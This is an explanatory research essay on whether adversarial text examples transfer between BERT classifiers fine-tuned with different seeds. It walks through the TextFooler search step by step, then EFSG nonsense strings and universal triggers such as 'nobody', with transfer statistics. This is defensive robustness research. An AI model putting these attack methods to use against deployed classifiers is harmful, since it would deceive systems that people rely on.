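# Do adversarial examples transfer between separately fine-tuned BERT classifiers?

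## Fine-tuned models, word-substitution attacks and how transfer is measured

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer, although a person would answer as before. Text classifiers sort text into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or news topics, and an attack on one usually swaps a few words. The attacker searches for those swaps using one trained model, and the resulting example transfers if a second model, not used in the search, also misclassifies it. Much of the research uses BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, and most direct measurements of transfer between BERT classifiers date from 2020 and 2021.

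### One recipe, many models

Training a BERT classifier takes two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018, *BERT*). Pre-training uses about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and the English Wikipedia. With 15% of the words or word pieces hidden, the network learns to predict them from the text on both sides. It also learns to tell whether one passage followed another in the original document. The result is a set of weights, about 110 million in the base version and 340 million in the large one.

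Fine-tuning turns those weights into a classifier. A special marker precedes every text, and the vector that the network computes at that position (768 numbers in the base version) serves as a summary of the text. Fine-tuning adds one new layer, which converts the summary into a score for each label. Training on labelled examples then adjusts the new layer and all the pre-trained weights together. Devlin and colleagues report that any of their results can be reproduced in an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, a specialised Google processor, so anyone who has the pre-trained weights can quickly make many classifiers from them.

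These classifiers end up with different weights unless they share a random seed, the number that determines every random choice in training. Training is random in three ways. The new layer starts from random values. The training examples arrive in a random order, a few at a time, and because each adjustment starts from the weights left by the previous one, a different order leads to different final weights. Dropout, a standard way to reduce memorisation of the training data, sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero at every step. A *fine-tuned instance*, or simply an instance, is one set of weights produced by this process with one seed.

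The seed directly sets very few of the model's starting weights. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) used a large BERT whose new layer held 2,048 of 340 million parameters, or 0.0006%. They fine-tuned it 2,100 times, changing only the seeds. They crossed 25 sets of starting weights for the new layer with 25 data orders on each of three small tasks, and 15 with 15 on a larger one. The two sources of chance mattered about equally. On MRPC, a task of spotting paraphrases, fixing either one hardly narrowed the spread of validation scores. The standard deviation was 0.061 across all runs, 0.058 among runs with the same starting weights and 0.059 among runs with the same data order.

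Part of that spread comes from failed runs. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) traced many failures to a missing correction in the optimiser that most people then used. Without it, 48% of runs on RTE, an inference task with about 2,500 training examples, ended below 55% accuracy, which is close to guessing. Restoring the correction made the results far more stable. They associate the problem with datasets of fewer than 10,000 training examples. Most datasets in the attack literature are much larger, but MR, a repeatedly used set of short film reviews, has about 9,000.

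Instances that train properly can perform almost identically on held-out examples but very differently on unfamiliar kinds of sentences. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 instances of the base model on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Only the initial weights of the classification layer and the order of the training data varied. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out examples, and any two instances gave the same label to 93.1% of those examples on average. The paper also tested sentence pairs that the training data hardly prepares a model for, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0% to 66% across instances. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation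 Dissimilarity* (2023), the 100 instances fall into two groups, one that uses syntax and one that treats a sentence more or less as a bag of words, and the groups occupy separate low-error regions of weight space.

Models with similar accuracy can also disagree about individual texts. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), 1,000 fine-tunings of the base model on MRPC had test error rates with a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation over the underlying population of texts was only 0.21 points. The fine-tuned models were therefore nearly equally good and differed mostly in which test examples they got wrong. For the large model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so quality did differ between seeds.

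An adversarial example is an unusual text close to a model's decision boundary, so agreement between two fine-tuned models on ordinary test sentences is a poor predictor of whether the same edit will make both misclassify a text.

### How a word-substitution attack works

A word-substitution attack replaces words with near-synonyms until the model under attack, the *source model*, changes its answer. The attack's progress is easiest to track with the *margin*, which is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one. The margin is positive when the model is correct, negative when it is wrong, and near zero when the text is close to the boundary between labels. The attacker wants to push the margin below zero with a *valid* adversarial example, meaning one that a human reader would still give the original label.

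*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack that appears most often in work on BERT. The attacker can submit texts to the source model and see its scores, but has no access to its weights or training data. One example starts with a line from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Three word substitutions changed the model's classification from negative to positive. That model was an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word, but TextFooler searches for substitutions in the same way when it attacks BERT. The paper prints the sentences without the intermediate scores, so the scores in the following walk-through are made up to show the arithmetic.

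The search begins by ranking the words. It deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened sentence and records how far the score of the correct label falls:

importance of word *w* = F(X) − F(X without *w*)

Here X is the text and F is the source model's score for the correct label. If deleting a word flips the label, the formula also adds the rise in the new label's score, which ranks the word higher. Suppose the full sentence scores 0.90 for "negative" and 0.62 without "contrived". The importance of "contrived" is then 0.28. "Totally" has an importance of 0.15, "situations" has 0.11, and every other word has less. The attack removes function words such as "the" from the list because replacing them tends to make the sentence ungrammatical.

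TextFooler then looks up the top-ranked word's 50 nearest neighbours in a collection of word vectors built for finding synonyms, and keeps those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the same part of speech. It substitutes each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate network that represents whole sentences as vectors, to measure how similar the new sentence is to the old one. It discards candidates whose sentence similarity is below a set threshold.

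If no surviving candidate flips the label, TextFooler keeps the one that lowers the score most, provided that it lowers the score at all, and moves on to the next word. In the example, "engineered" replaces "contrived" in this way, and "fully" replaces "totally". Suppose that two candidates for "situations" would flip the label. "Predicaments" would lower the score for "negative" to 0.40, and "circumstances" would lower it to 0.48. When candidates flip the label, TextFooler chooses the one closest in meaning to the original word, even if another lowers the score further, so it picks "circumstances" and stops.

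| Replacement | Score for "negative" | Score for "positive" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0.10 | +0.80 |
| contrived → engineered | 0.71 | 0.29 | +0.42 |
| totally → fully | 0.58 | 0.42 | +0.16 |
| situations → circumstances | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.04 |

TextFooler's stopping rule matters for transfer because the attack is not designed to move a text far past the decision boundary. Among substitutions that change the predicted label, it may pass over the one that would move the text furthest. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) point out in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that this generally makes the last substitution the weakest. A second model with a slightly different boundary could therefore still classify the same sentence correctly, by a small margin.

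TextFooler's synonym vectors, part-of-speech check and sentence encoder are the same whichever classifier is under attack, but its ranking of words and its choice among candidate replacements depend on the source model's scores. Against BERT on the MR reviews, TextFooler cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% while replacing about one word in six, using an average of 166 queries per review. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Knowing which words matter to the source model clearly helps an attacker a lot. The experiment does not show whether a different instance of the classifier would have produced the same ranking.

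Papers also differ in how strictly they describe TextFooler's limits on word substitutions. Jin and colleagues give a minimum word similarity of 0.7, while Hauser and colleagues give 0.5, which allows looser synonyms. Success rates from two papers are comparable only if both used the same minimum.

Two other attacks, PWWS and a genetic attack, recur in the measurements. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, a greedy search that first finds the most damaging WordNet synonym for each word. It then makes the replacements in order of damage, weighted by how much the original word matters to the prediction, until the label changes. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the genetic attack, which keeps a population of differently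 edited versions of the text. In each generation it creates new versions by combining the edits of two parents and adding a random replacement, until one version fools the model. Because the genetic attack involves chance, two runs against the same instance can end in different edits, whereas TextFooler and PWWS follow a fixed procedure and should give the same text each time.

### Counting transfers

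To measure transfer, a researcher collects the edited texts that fool the source model and tests them on a second model, the *target model*. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formula. If P adversarial examples fool the source and Q of these also fool the target, the transfer rate is Q/P.

The formula leaves one matter open. The target may have misclassified some of the original texts before anyone edited them, and an error that was there all along is no success for the attack. A stricter *transfer rate* leaves those texts out:

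transfer rate = (texts that fool the source, which the target classified correctly before the edit and misclassifies after it) ÷ (texts that fool the source, which the target classified correctly before the edit)

Suppose an attack succeeds on 850 of 1,000 texts that the source model classifies correctly. This rate is realistic, since in experiments by Hauser and colleagues TextFooler succeeded on 85% of its attempts against BERT on AG News, a collection of news items in four topics. Suppose also that the target model misclassifies 30 of the 850 original texts, and that it misclassifies 340 of the other 820 after the attack edits them. The transfer rate is then 340/820, or 41.5%. Counting the 30 as transfers, on the assumption that the target also misclassifies their edited versions, raises the rate to 370/850, or 43.5%.

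The gap of two percentage points between the strict and looser counts widens as the target gets worse. With a target that errs on 10% of the originals, the same strict rate of 41.5% would be 47.3% under the looser count. A badly trained instance could therefore seem highly susceptible to transferred attacks merely because it makes many mistakes. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) uses the looser count. It defines the transfer rate as the percentage of the source's adversarial examples that the target misclassifies, including those whose originals the target already misclassified. Jin and colleagues instead report the target's accuracy on the transferred texts, so a high number in their results means little transfer.

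The choice of texts introduces some random error into the measured transfer rates. Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset and tried 500 of the successful edits on each target. With 500 edits, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points from the choice of texts alone. Using another pair of seeds could change the rate further.

Every rate of this kind also measures only whether the target misclassifies the edited text. An edited review that cuts the target's margin from +0.80 to +0.02 counts as a failure to transfer, just like one that leaves the margin unchanged.

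### What counts as another model

"Another model" can mean several things, and a transfer rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind the researcher tested. The kind most similar to the source model is a *reseeded* model, which is fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights with the same data and settings but a different seed. McCoy and colleagues' 100 instances are reseeded models of one another. A *re-tuned* model starts from the same pre-trained weights, but its fine-tuning data or settings are also different. Jin and colleagues, for instance, re-tuned BERT after adding adversarial examples to the training set.

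Models with different pre-training or a different design are less closely related. RoBERTa and ALBERT resemble BERT in architecture but start from other pre-trained weights, while LSTMs and convolutional networks share neither weights nor structure with it. Published tables can group different kinds of models under one label. In the comparison of architectures by Yuan and colleagues, "BERT" covers the original BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, so a rate "from BERT to BERT" is an average over several pairings, some between models with different pre-training.

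Reseeded models also provide a baseline for measuring transfer. Some targets are fragile and misclassify a large share of any adversarial text. To account for this, Yuan and colleagues trained each model twice with different random initialisation and measured the transfer from one copy to the other. They subtracted this *same-recipe baseline* from the other transfer rates when comparing the effects of factors such as architecture and vocabulary. In their hypothetical example, attacks on model C fool model A 70% of the time and model B 50% of the time, while the baselines are 90% for A and 60% for B. Transfer from C is therefore 20 points below the baseline for A but only 10 points below it for B, which suggests that C has more in common with B.

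Besides serving as a correction, the baseline comes closest to directly answering whether adversarial examples transfer between separately fine-tuned BERTs, because the two models in a reseeded pair differ only in their random seed.

### Replaying an attack and running it again

A transfer test uses a *replayed* attack, in which the researcher takes text edited by a search against the source model and shows it to the target unchanged. In a *fresh* attack, the researcher runs a new search against the target, using the target's own scores to rank words and choose substitutes. A target can misclassify the text from both attacks, from only one, or from neither.

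| | Fresh attack fails | Fresh attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Replayed attack fails** | The old edits do not work, and the search finds no others. The target may really be more robust. | The old edits do not work, but others do. The target is still vulnerable, in different places. |
| **Replayed attack succeeds** | The old edits work, although the search did not find them or any others. The search was too weak. | The old edits work, and the search also finds edits that do. The target is vulnerable, at least partly in the same places. |

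Replaying old adversarial texts on a target model shows whether those texts fool it, but not whether a fresh search against it would succeed. If a replay fails, the target may be robust, or it may be as fragile as the source but have different weak points. A successful replay is more informative, provided that the target classified the original text correctly, because it proves that the target has at least one adversarial example, even if a fresh search fails to find it.

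Alzantot and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial film reviews against an LSTM sentiment classifier, added them to the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model classified nearly all of those reviews correctly, but it was no more robust to attack on the test set than the original. This is an extreme case, because the new model had trained on the adversarial reviews and could have memorised them. A BERT classifier fine-tuned with a different random seed has not trained on the adversarial text, so its errors on that text are a fairer test of transfer.

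A fresh attack's success rate is a share of all the texts the attacker tried, while a transfer rate is a share of only those that had already fooled the source model. In the worked count above, the 41.5% transfer rate corresponds to 340 of the original 1,000 texts, or 34%. Comparing 41.5% directly with a fresh success rate of 85% would therefore make the old edits look better than they are.

### Three views of what transfer reveals

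There are three broad views on whether adversarial examples transfer between separately fine-tuned BERT classifiers. One is that text that fools one classifier should usually fool another, because they all start from the same pre-trained weights and learn from similar data, and so end up with much the same weaknesses.

Another view is that the attack overfits to the one fine-tuned model whose scores guided the search. On this view, the search exploits accidental features of that model's decision boundary, so the examples it finds will often fail on a second model, even though a separate search would fool that model just as easily.

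Hauser and colleagues take a third position. They argue that the substitutions in most successful attacks damage the meaning of the text so much that a wrong answer, whether from one model or several, reflects the damaged text more than any weakness in BERT.

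## The view that every tuning of BERT has the same weak spots

The best-developed argument for why models with a common background should share weaknesses comes from research on images.

### Fragile features that every model learns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that a classifier trained only for accuracy uses any pattern that helps to predict the label, including patterns that people do not notice and that an attacker can easily reverse. They define a feature as a function f that turns an input x into a number. With the two labels written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if it points to the correct label on average:

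E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is *robustly useful* if it still does so after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change δ to every input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A *non-robust* feature meets the first condition but not the second.

A made-up example with film reviews shows how this can happen. Half the reviews in a training set use the word "film", for which the feature f is +1, and half use "flick", for which f is −1. The label y is +1 for praise and −1 for complaint. In 60% of the reviews, "film" goes with praise or "flick" with complaint, so the average of y · f(x) is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the feature is useful. But an attacker can make y · f(x) equal −1 for every review by swapping one word for the other where needed, without changing what the review means.

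Two classifiers fine-tuned on these reviews could both reduce their training error by using the feature, so the same swap would push both towards the wrong label. The size of the push depends on how heavily each classifier relies on the feature. Ilyas and colleagues predict transfer only to classifiers that use the same features "in a similar manner". Two classifiers could learn the same fragile words, yet three swaps might change one classifier's answer and not the other's.

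Ilyas and colleagues' evidence all comes from images. In one experiment, they chose a wrong class at random for each image, added a barely visible perturbation that made a trained classifier choose that class, and relabelled the image as that class. The new labels looked wrong to people, but a new classifier trained on these images still got 63.3% of ordinary test images right on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, where guessing would get 10%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the classes of ordinary images.

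In a variant of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave each original class its own fixed wrong label. They made these pictures with a single ResNet-50 and trained five network designs on them. When the designs were trained normally instead, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled those that had learned more from the pictures. One would expect this if transfer comes from shared fragile features.

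A reader can see every changed word in a text, so a text classifier's fragile features would have to lie in differences between words that people treat as interchangeable. Applying the argument to text therefore requires assuming that there are enough of these differences to change a BERT classifier's answer, which the image experiments cannot show.

### Random word strings that fool five BERTs

Di Giovanni and Brambilla (2020), in *EFSG* (Evolutionary Fooling Sentences Generator), tested the idea directly on BERT. They fine-tuned BERT base several times with different random seeds and tried the same adversarial texts on the resulting models. These texts were strings of random words rather than edited sentences. The EFSG method changes the strings until a classifier confidently labels them positive.

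Di Giovanni and Brambilla used two tasks, CoLA and MRPC. CoLA, which Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018) introduced in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, contains 10,657 English sentences from the linguistics literature, and the classifier decides whether each is grammatical. MRPC contains 5,800 pairs of sentences from news reports, and a positive label means the two are paraphrases. For MRPC, Di Giovanni and Brambilla kept one sentence of the pair fixed ("The largest gains were seen in prices, new orders, inventories and exports") and searched for the other.

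The search begins with a single string, nine words long for CoLA and 12 for MRPC. It draws the words at random from the training set, favoring common words, and makes 5,000 variants by replacing one word in each. The source model then scores each variant from 0 to 1 for the positive label. A string's chance of becoming a parent of the next generation is proportional to its score. To make a new string, the search takes each word from one of two parents with even odds, then replaces one word at random.

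In the EFSG search, the source model scores 625,000 strings over 125 generations for CoLA and 1.25 million over 250 generations for MRPC. TextFooler averaged only 166 queries per review. EFSG also has no original meaning to preserve. One of its CoLA strings, "round dog students loved the phrase over waffles arrived", scored 0.986 for being grammatical.

A classifier normally gives the positive label to anything it scores above 0.5. Di Giovanni and Brambilla also wanted to count confident errors, so they set a stricter threshold at the score that 75% of the positive training examples exceed, which was 0.975 for CoLA and 0.9775 for MRPC. At the CoLA threshold the margin is −0.95, far below the margin of zero at which TextFooler stops.

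Five runs of the search against one BERT base classifier produced five sets of strings. These were tested on four other BERT base classifiers and on fine-tuned versions of BERT large and RoBERTa.

| Target | CoLA strings misclassified | MRPC strings misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base, reseeded | 99% | 97% |
| BERT large | 84% | 77% |
| RoBERTa base | 48% | 46% |

Far fewer strings passed the high-confidence threshold on the reseeded models, about 40% for CoLA and 60% for MRPC. Di Giovanni and Brambilla nevertheless concluded that the "weakness of the models are independent of the fine-tuning process".

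The differences between targets support the idea that pre-training matters. RoBERTa base, which differs from BERT base mainly in its pre-training, misclassified about half as many strings. BERT large, which also starts from its own pre-trained weights, had an error rate between the two. However, for almost every CoLA set, more strings passed the high-confidence threshold on BERT large than on BERT base. The larger model was wrong less often, but when it was wrong, it was more often very confident.

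RoBERTa resisted the old CoLA strings but was still vulnerable, partly to other strings. When Di Giovanni and Brambilla ran a new search against it on CoLA, the average scores rose higher than in the search against BERT base. On MRPC, new searches against RoBERTa and BERT large found no strings above the threshold.

### What the EFSG percentages measure

Misclassification rates of 99% and 97% could arise without shared weak spots, because all the strings push towards the positive label, which is the more common one in both datasets. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) gives the positive share of the training data as 70.5% for CoLA and 67.4% for MRPC. *GLUE* (2018), which introduced the benchmark containing both tasks, gives 68% for MRPC. A classifier that ignored the text and always gave the positive label a score of 0.7 would misclassify every EFSG string, and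 so would every other classifier like it, although the search had found no weak spot in any of them.

CoLA may make such a default more likely. Its ungrammatical sentences come from linguists' examples, which usually break one rule and are otherwise ordinary English. It contains few, if any, random word strings labeled "ungrammatical", so a classifier trained on it could easily label such strings grammatical.

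Class balance cannot be the whole explanation. The CoLA strings' average score on the reseeded models was almost 1, well above the 0.7 expected from class frequencies alone. RoBERTa, trained on the same unbalanced data, misclassified only about half the strings. BERT base also did not label every nonsense string a paraphrase. Di Giovanni and Brambilla tried six other fixed sentences from MRPC, and for three of them the search found no string that the model classified as a paraphrase.

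Scoring the random strings from before the search on the four reseeded models would help to settle how much the search contributed. If those models already classified 95% of the strings as grammatical, the later 99% would be weak evidence of transfer, but if they started at 30%, it would be strong evidence. Di Giovanni and Brambilla do not report these scores. They plot how the average score rises from one generation to the next, but only for the model under attack.

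The strict transfer rate counts only texts that the target classified correctly before the edit. It has no direct equivalent here because an EFSG string is not an edited version of a text with a known label.

The figures of 40% and 60% avoid part of this problem because a preference for the common label would not give scores above 0.97. However, it is unclear what they are percentages of. Di Giovanni and Brambilla define the fraction of fooling strings as the number of strings above the threshold divided by all 5,000 in a generation. By that definition, 40% means 2,000 strings per set, whether or not they had passed the threshold on the source model. Elsewhere they describe the 40% as a share of the "sentences generated fooling the first model", which would make it a transfer rate at high confidence.

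The two readings can give quite different answers. If only 2,500 of the 5,000 strings had passed on the source model and 2,000 passed on a target, the transfer rate could be as high as 80%. The high-confidence figures therefore do not necessarily show a loss of 60% or 40% in transfer.

The threshold is also close to the scores the search typically reached on MRPC. Three sample strings scored between 0.9771 and 0.9798 on the source model, one of them below the threshold of 0.9775. If a second instance scored one of these strings just 0.003 lower, the string would not count as fooling it, although both models would still give the wrong answer with near certainty.

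The five sets of 5,000 strings are closer to five independent trials than to 25,000, because each set was derived from one random string and its members can share whole phrases. Three sample CoLA strings, for example, all have "students", a verb and "the phrase" in the same positions. If one instance treats that fragment as a sign of a grammatical sentence, it may classify thousands of related strings as grammatical. All five MRPC trials also used the same fixed sentence.

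The MRPC strings suggest what the instances might have in common. One of them, "more results arrive new been in imported the seen how I ordered", shares "new", "in", "the" and "seen" with the fixed sentence, and its "ordered" and "imported" resemble "orders" and "exports". Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, found that 75% to 90% of the correct predictions of BERT-based classifiers on many GLUE benchmark tasks stayed the same when the words were randomly shuffled. They attribute this to superficial cues, such as how similar the individual words of two paired sentences are. Every instance could learn such a cue from the training data, and a string found by searching against one instance would then exploit it in all of them.

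### Phrases that work on almost any input

Universal triggers are further evidence that classifiers learn exploitable patterns from their data. A trigger is a short sequence of words or symbols that causes the same error when added to many different texts. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) find one by starting with a filler such as "the the the" and repeatedly replacing its words. They choose replacements using the model's gradients, which estimate how each replacement would change the error, and average over batches of texts so that the trigger isn't tailored to any single text. Unlike TextFooler and EFSG, this method requires access to the source model's weights.

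Wallace and colleagues' clearest case of transfer uses SNLI, a dataset on which a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They built triggers from two classifiers and tested them on a third that used different word representations. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence cut the third classifier's accuracy from 90.88% to 0.50% on pairs where that sentence followed from the first.

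This weakness comes from the dataset, because "nobody" has the strongest statistical association with contradiction of any word in SNLI's second sentences. Wallace and colleagues also tried other strongly associated words, without searching against a model. "No", "tv" and "naked" each reduced one classifier's accuracy on the same kind of pair to below 4%. An attacker could find the weakness by counting words in the training set, and any classifier that learned the same association would share it.

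Triggers for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, transferred less well. Wallace and colleagues made a trigger against one model that caused it to answer "donald trump" to 48.3% of "who" questions. The same trigger worked on 21.9%, 15.4% and 4.2% of these questions with three other models. They then trained a second copy of the source model with a different random seed and searched for a trigger against both copies together. The new trigger worked less often on the original model (34.4%) but more often on the other three (28.9%, 33.5% and 7.3%). Part of the first trigger's success evidently depended on the particular copy it was made against. Results for other types of question were more mixed, and adding the second copy made no difference for "why" questions.

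None of those models was a BERT classifier, but Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested one in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*. They used a text generator to find triggers that read more like ordinary English, such as "combined energy efficiency". Triggers made against an LSTM sentiment classifier lowered BERT's accuracy by 13.91 percentage points on positive film reviews (from 92.86% to 78.95%) and by 51.19 points on negative ones (from 91.15% to 39.96%). Triggers made against BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 41.26 points on positive reviews and 25.33 points on negative ones.

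BERT and an LSTM have little in common besides their training data, so the weakness they shared in these experiments probably came from the film reviews. Two instances of BERT also share that data. But triggers are a favourable case for transfer, because the search selects words that work across a whole dataset. A word-substitution attack only has to change one model's prediction on one text, so its edits may depend much more on that model's exact margin.

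### Texts that are easy to attack on several models

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, ask a different question, namely whether some original texts are easy to attack whichever model an attacker chooses. For each text and model, they measure the smallest change that flips the answer:

δ(x, k) = the smallest distance G(x, x′) over all permitted edits x′ that change model k's answer to x

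Here G measures how much the edit changes the text, for instance as the distance between a sentence encoder's vectors for the two versions. With TextFooler as the attack, Raina and Gales call a text *attackable* if this smallest distance is below 0.15 and *robust* if it is above 0.35. They call a text *universally attackable* if it is attackable on every model in the comparison.

They measured these distances on BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, then trained small detectors to recognise attackable texts from each model's internal representation of them. They tested the detectors on new texts and a fourth model, ELECTRA, neither of which was used to train them. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are attackable with the share of attackable texts that are flagged, and has a maximum of 1. For texts that were attackable on all four models, the detectors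 scored 0.281 on film reviews and 0.435 on tweets. Flagging the texts on which the models were least confident scored at best 0.110 and 0.300.

The detectors were far from accurate, but some of what they learned about vulnerable texts carried over to a model with different pre-training. Two instances of BERT are more closely related than BERT and ELECTRA, so they probably also overlap in which texts are easy to attack. This is an inference, because Raina and Gales did not compare seeds.

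A text's attackability also depends heavily on which edits the attack permits. Raina and Gales ranked the same texts by the size of the smallest change that fooled the model under TextFooler and under BAE, an attack in which a language model proposes the replacement words. The correlation between the two rankings was below 0.2 for every model and dataset, and only 0.059 for BERT on film reviews. Four attacks each fooled BERT on between 64% and 81% of the reviews it had classified correctly, and at least one attack succeeded on 96.1% of those reviews.

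A universally attackable text may still not produce an adversarial example that transfers. Raina and Gales searched for attacks on each model separately, so the swap that changes BERT's answer to a review might be entirely different from the one that changes ELECTRA's. Their results support the claim that models share vulnerable texts, which is weaker than the claim that the same edits fool them.

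### Stronger attacks find more of what models share

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), a more recent image study, measures how much of an attack's success depends on shared features. For each classifier they attacked, the researchers trained four more that differed only in the random seed. They measured how much the average output of those four changed between the original image and its adversarial version, then divided that change by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the other four classifiers' average output shifts about as much as it would for a real change of class. A value near 0 means that the attack exploits what they call an adversarial bug, a blind spot of one particular set of weights.

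The result depended on how much the attacker could change each pixel value. With a limit of 3 steps out of 255, the attack reduced the source model's accuracy to 3.7%, but 39.6% of the successful examples had values below 0.10, meaning they hardly affected the model's reseeded copies. With a limit of 8 steps, only 0.2% had values that low.

The same pattern could explain why EFSG's strings transferred so well. EFSG makes hundreds of thousands of queries, doesn't have to preserve meaning, and keeps selecting strings with higher scores long after the source model has made an error. TextFooler is more like the weaker image attack, because it makes a few small changes and stops at the first error. EFSG's high transfer is therefore a poor guide to how well TextFooler's edits will transfer to a second instance.

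Crawford and colleagues' measure depends on differently seeded models learning much the same decision boundaries, and they warn that it may fail where performance varies a lot between training runs. The assumption holds for BERT on familiar text but not always on unfamiliar sentences, where the performance of McCoy and colleagues' 100 instances varied widely.

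## The view that an attack overfits to the model it was run against

A word-substitution search chooses its edits using the source model's scores, so the edits will usually damage that model more than another. This can happen even if the two models are equally fragile and share most of their weak spots.

### Why the best substitutions lose some of their effect

Suppose a teacher tests a hundred pupils and then gives the ten highest scorers another test of equal difficulty. Scores depend partly on ability, which carries over to the second test, and partly on luck, which doesn't. The top ten include more than their share of pupils who were lucky the first time, so their average will probably fall even though none of them has forgotten anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

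A search tests candidate substitutions on the source model in much the same way. Part of a candidate's effect would appear in every instance made by the same recipe, for example because the training data link a word to one label. The rest comes from accidents of one training run, such as the order in which the examples arrived. If d is the amount by which a substitution lowers the margin, its effects on the source model s and a reseeded model t are

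d_s = c + p_s

d_t = c + p_t

where c is the *shared* part of the damage and p_s and p_t are the *private* parts. The private parts average zero over all possible seeds, because any effect that the seeds have in common belongs to c. An attacker who picked substitutions without looking at any scores would therefore expect to do equal damage to both models. But an attacker who picks the substitution with the highest d_s tends to get one with a high p_s too. A high p_s gives no information about p_t, whose expected value is still zero, so the target should suffer less.

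How much less depends on how far each part varies from one candidate to the next. Assume for simplicity that the parts are independent and normally distributed across candidates, with mean zero and variances σ_c² (shared) and σ_p² (private). Then the expected damage to the target, given the damage to the source, is

E[d_t | d_s] = ρ · d_s, with ρ = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_p²)

If the shared part accounts for 70% of the variance, the damage to the target should be 70% of the damage measured on the source. The percentage is higher if substitutions do some harm on average, because selection inflates only the damage above that average.

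Suppose an attack has ten candidate replacements for one word, and the damage they do to the source model is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.78. The highest of ten normal draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate should do about 1.2 of damage to the source, with 0.84 shared with the other model and 0.36 private to the source. With 50 candidates, the best should do about 1.75, with 1.23 shared. A wider search therefore does more damage to both models, but the share that transfers stays at 70%.

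The surviving share is constant under the assumption that effects are normally distributed. If an instance is unusually sensitive to a few rare words, some candidates will have unusually large effects that are specific to it. A wider search is more likely to find those candidates, which lowers the surviving share.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), which studies machine-learning models in general, relates transfer to two factors. The first is gradient alignment, or how closely the input changes that raise one model's error fastest match those for the other model. The second is how much the error at an attacked input varies after retraining the source model on a new sample of data. If it varies a lot, the most damaging edit for one trained model may not be the most damaging for another, and the attack may fail to transfer.

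### Stopping at the first error

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. A source model and a reseeded model both classify a text correctly with a margin of 3.0. The margin is measured in raw scores, before the model converts them to probabilities. With two labels, a margin of 3.0 gives the correct label a probability of 95%. Each substitution lowers the margin by 1.2 on the source model and by 0.84 on the reseeded model, and the effects add up.

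| Substitutions | Margin on the source model | Margin on the reseeded model | Models that err |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.0 | +3.0 | neither |
| 1 | +1.8 | +2.16 | neither |
| 2 | +0.6 | +1.32 | neither |
| 3 | −0.6 | +0.48 | source only |
| 4 | −1.8 | −0.36 | both |

After three substitutions, the source model gives the correct label a probability of 35%, while the reseeded model still gives it 62%. An attack that stops at the first error ends here, and a researcher who then tests the text on the reseeded model will record a failure to transfer, even though one more substitution of the same kind would have caused both models to misclassify it.

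More generally, if both models start with margin M, the source errs once the damage to it exceeds M, but the reseeded model is expected to err only once that damage exceeds M/ρ. In the example, M/ρ is 3.0/0.7, or about 4.3, so the attacker has to push the source's margin down to about −1.3. The overshoot needed, M(1 − ρ)/ρ, grows with M, so texts that both models classify confidently should transfer worst when the attack stops at the first error.

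TextFooler stops replacing words once the model makes an error, which leaves little room to push the text far past the decision boundary. An attacker could continue, but each further replacement makes it more likely that a human reader would also change the label. Higher transfer may therefore mean fewer valid adversarial examples.

The example also shows that transfer can be low even when the models largely share a weakness. The models share 70% of the damage, but if every text in a test set behaved like this one, the transfer rate would be 0% if the attack stopped after three substitutions and 100% if it stopped after four. Real texts have different margins, so a measured rate would usually fall between the two, but it would still depend on when the attack stopped. To estimate how much of the damage is shared, a researcher would need to record how far each substitution lowers the target's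 margin.

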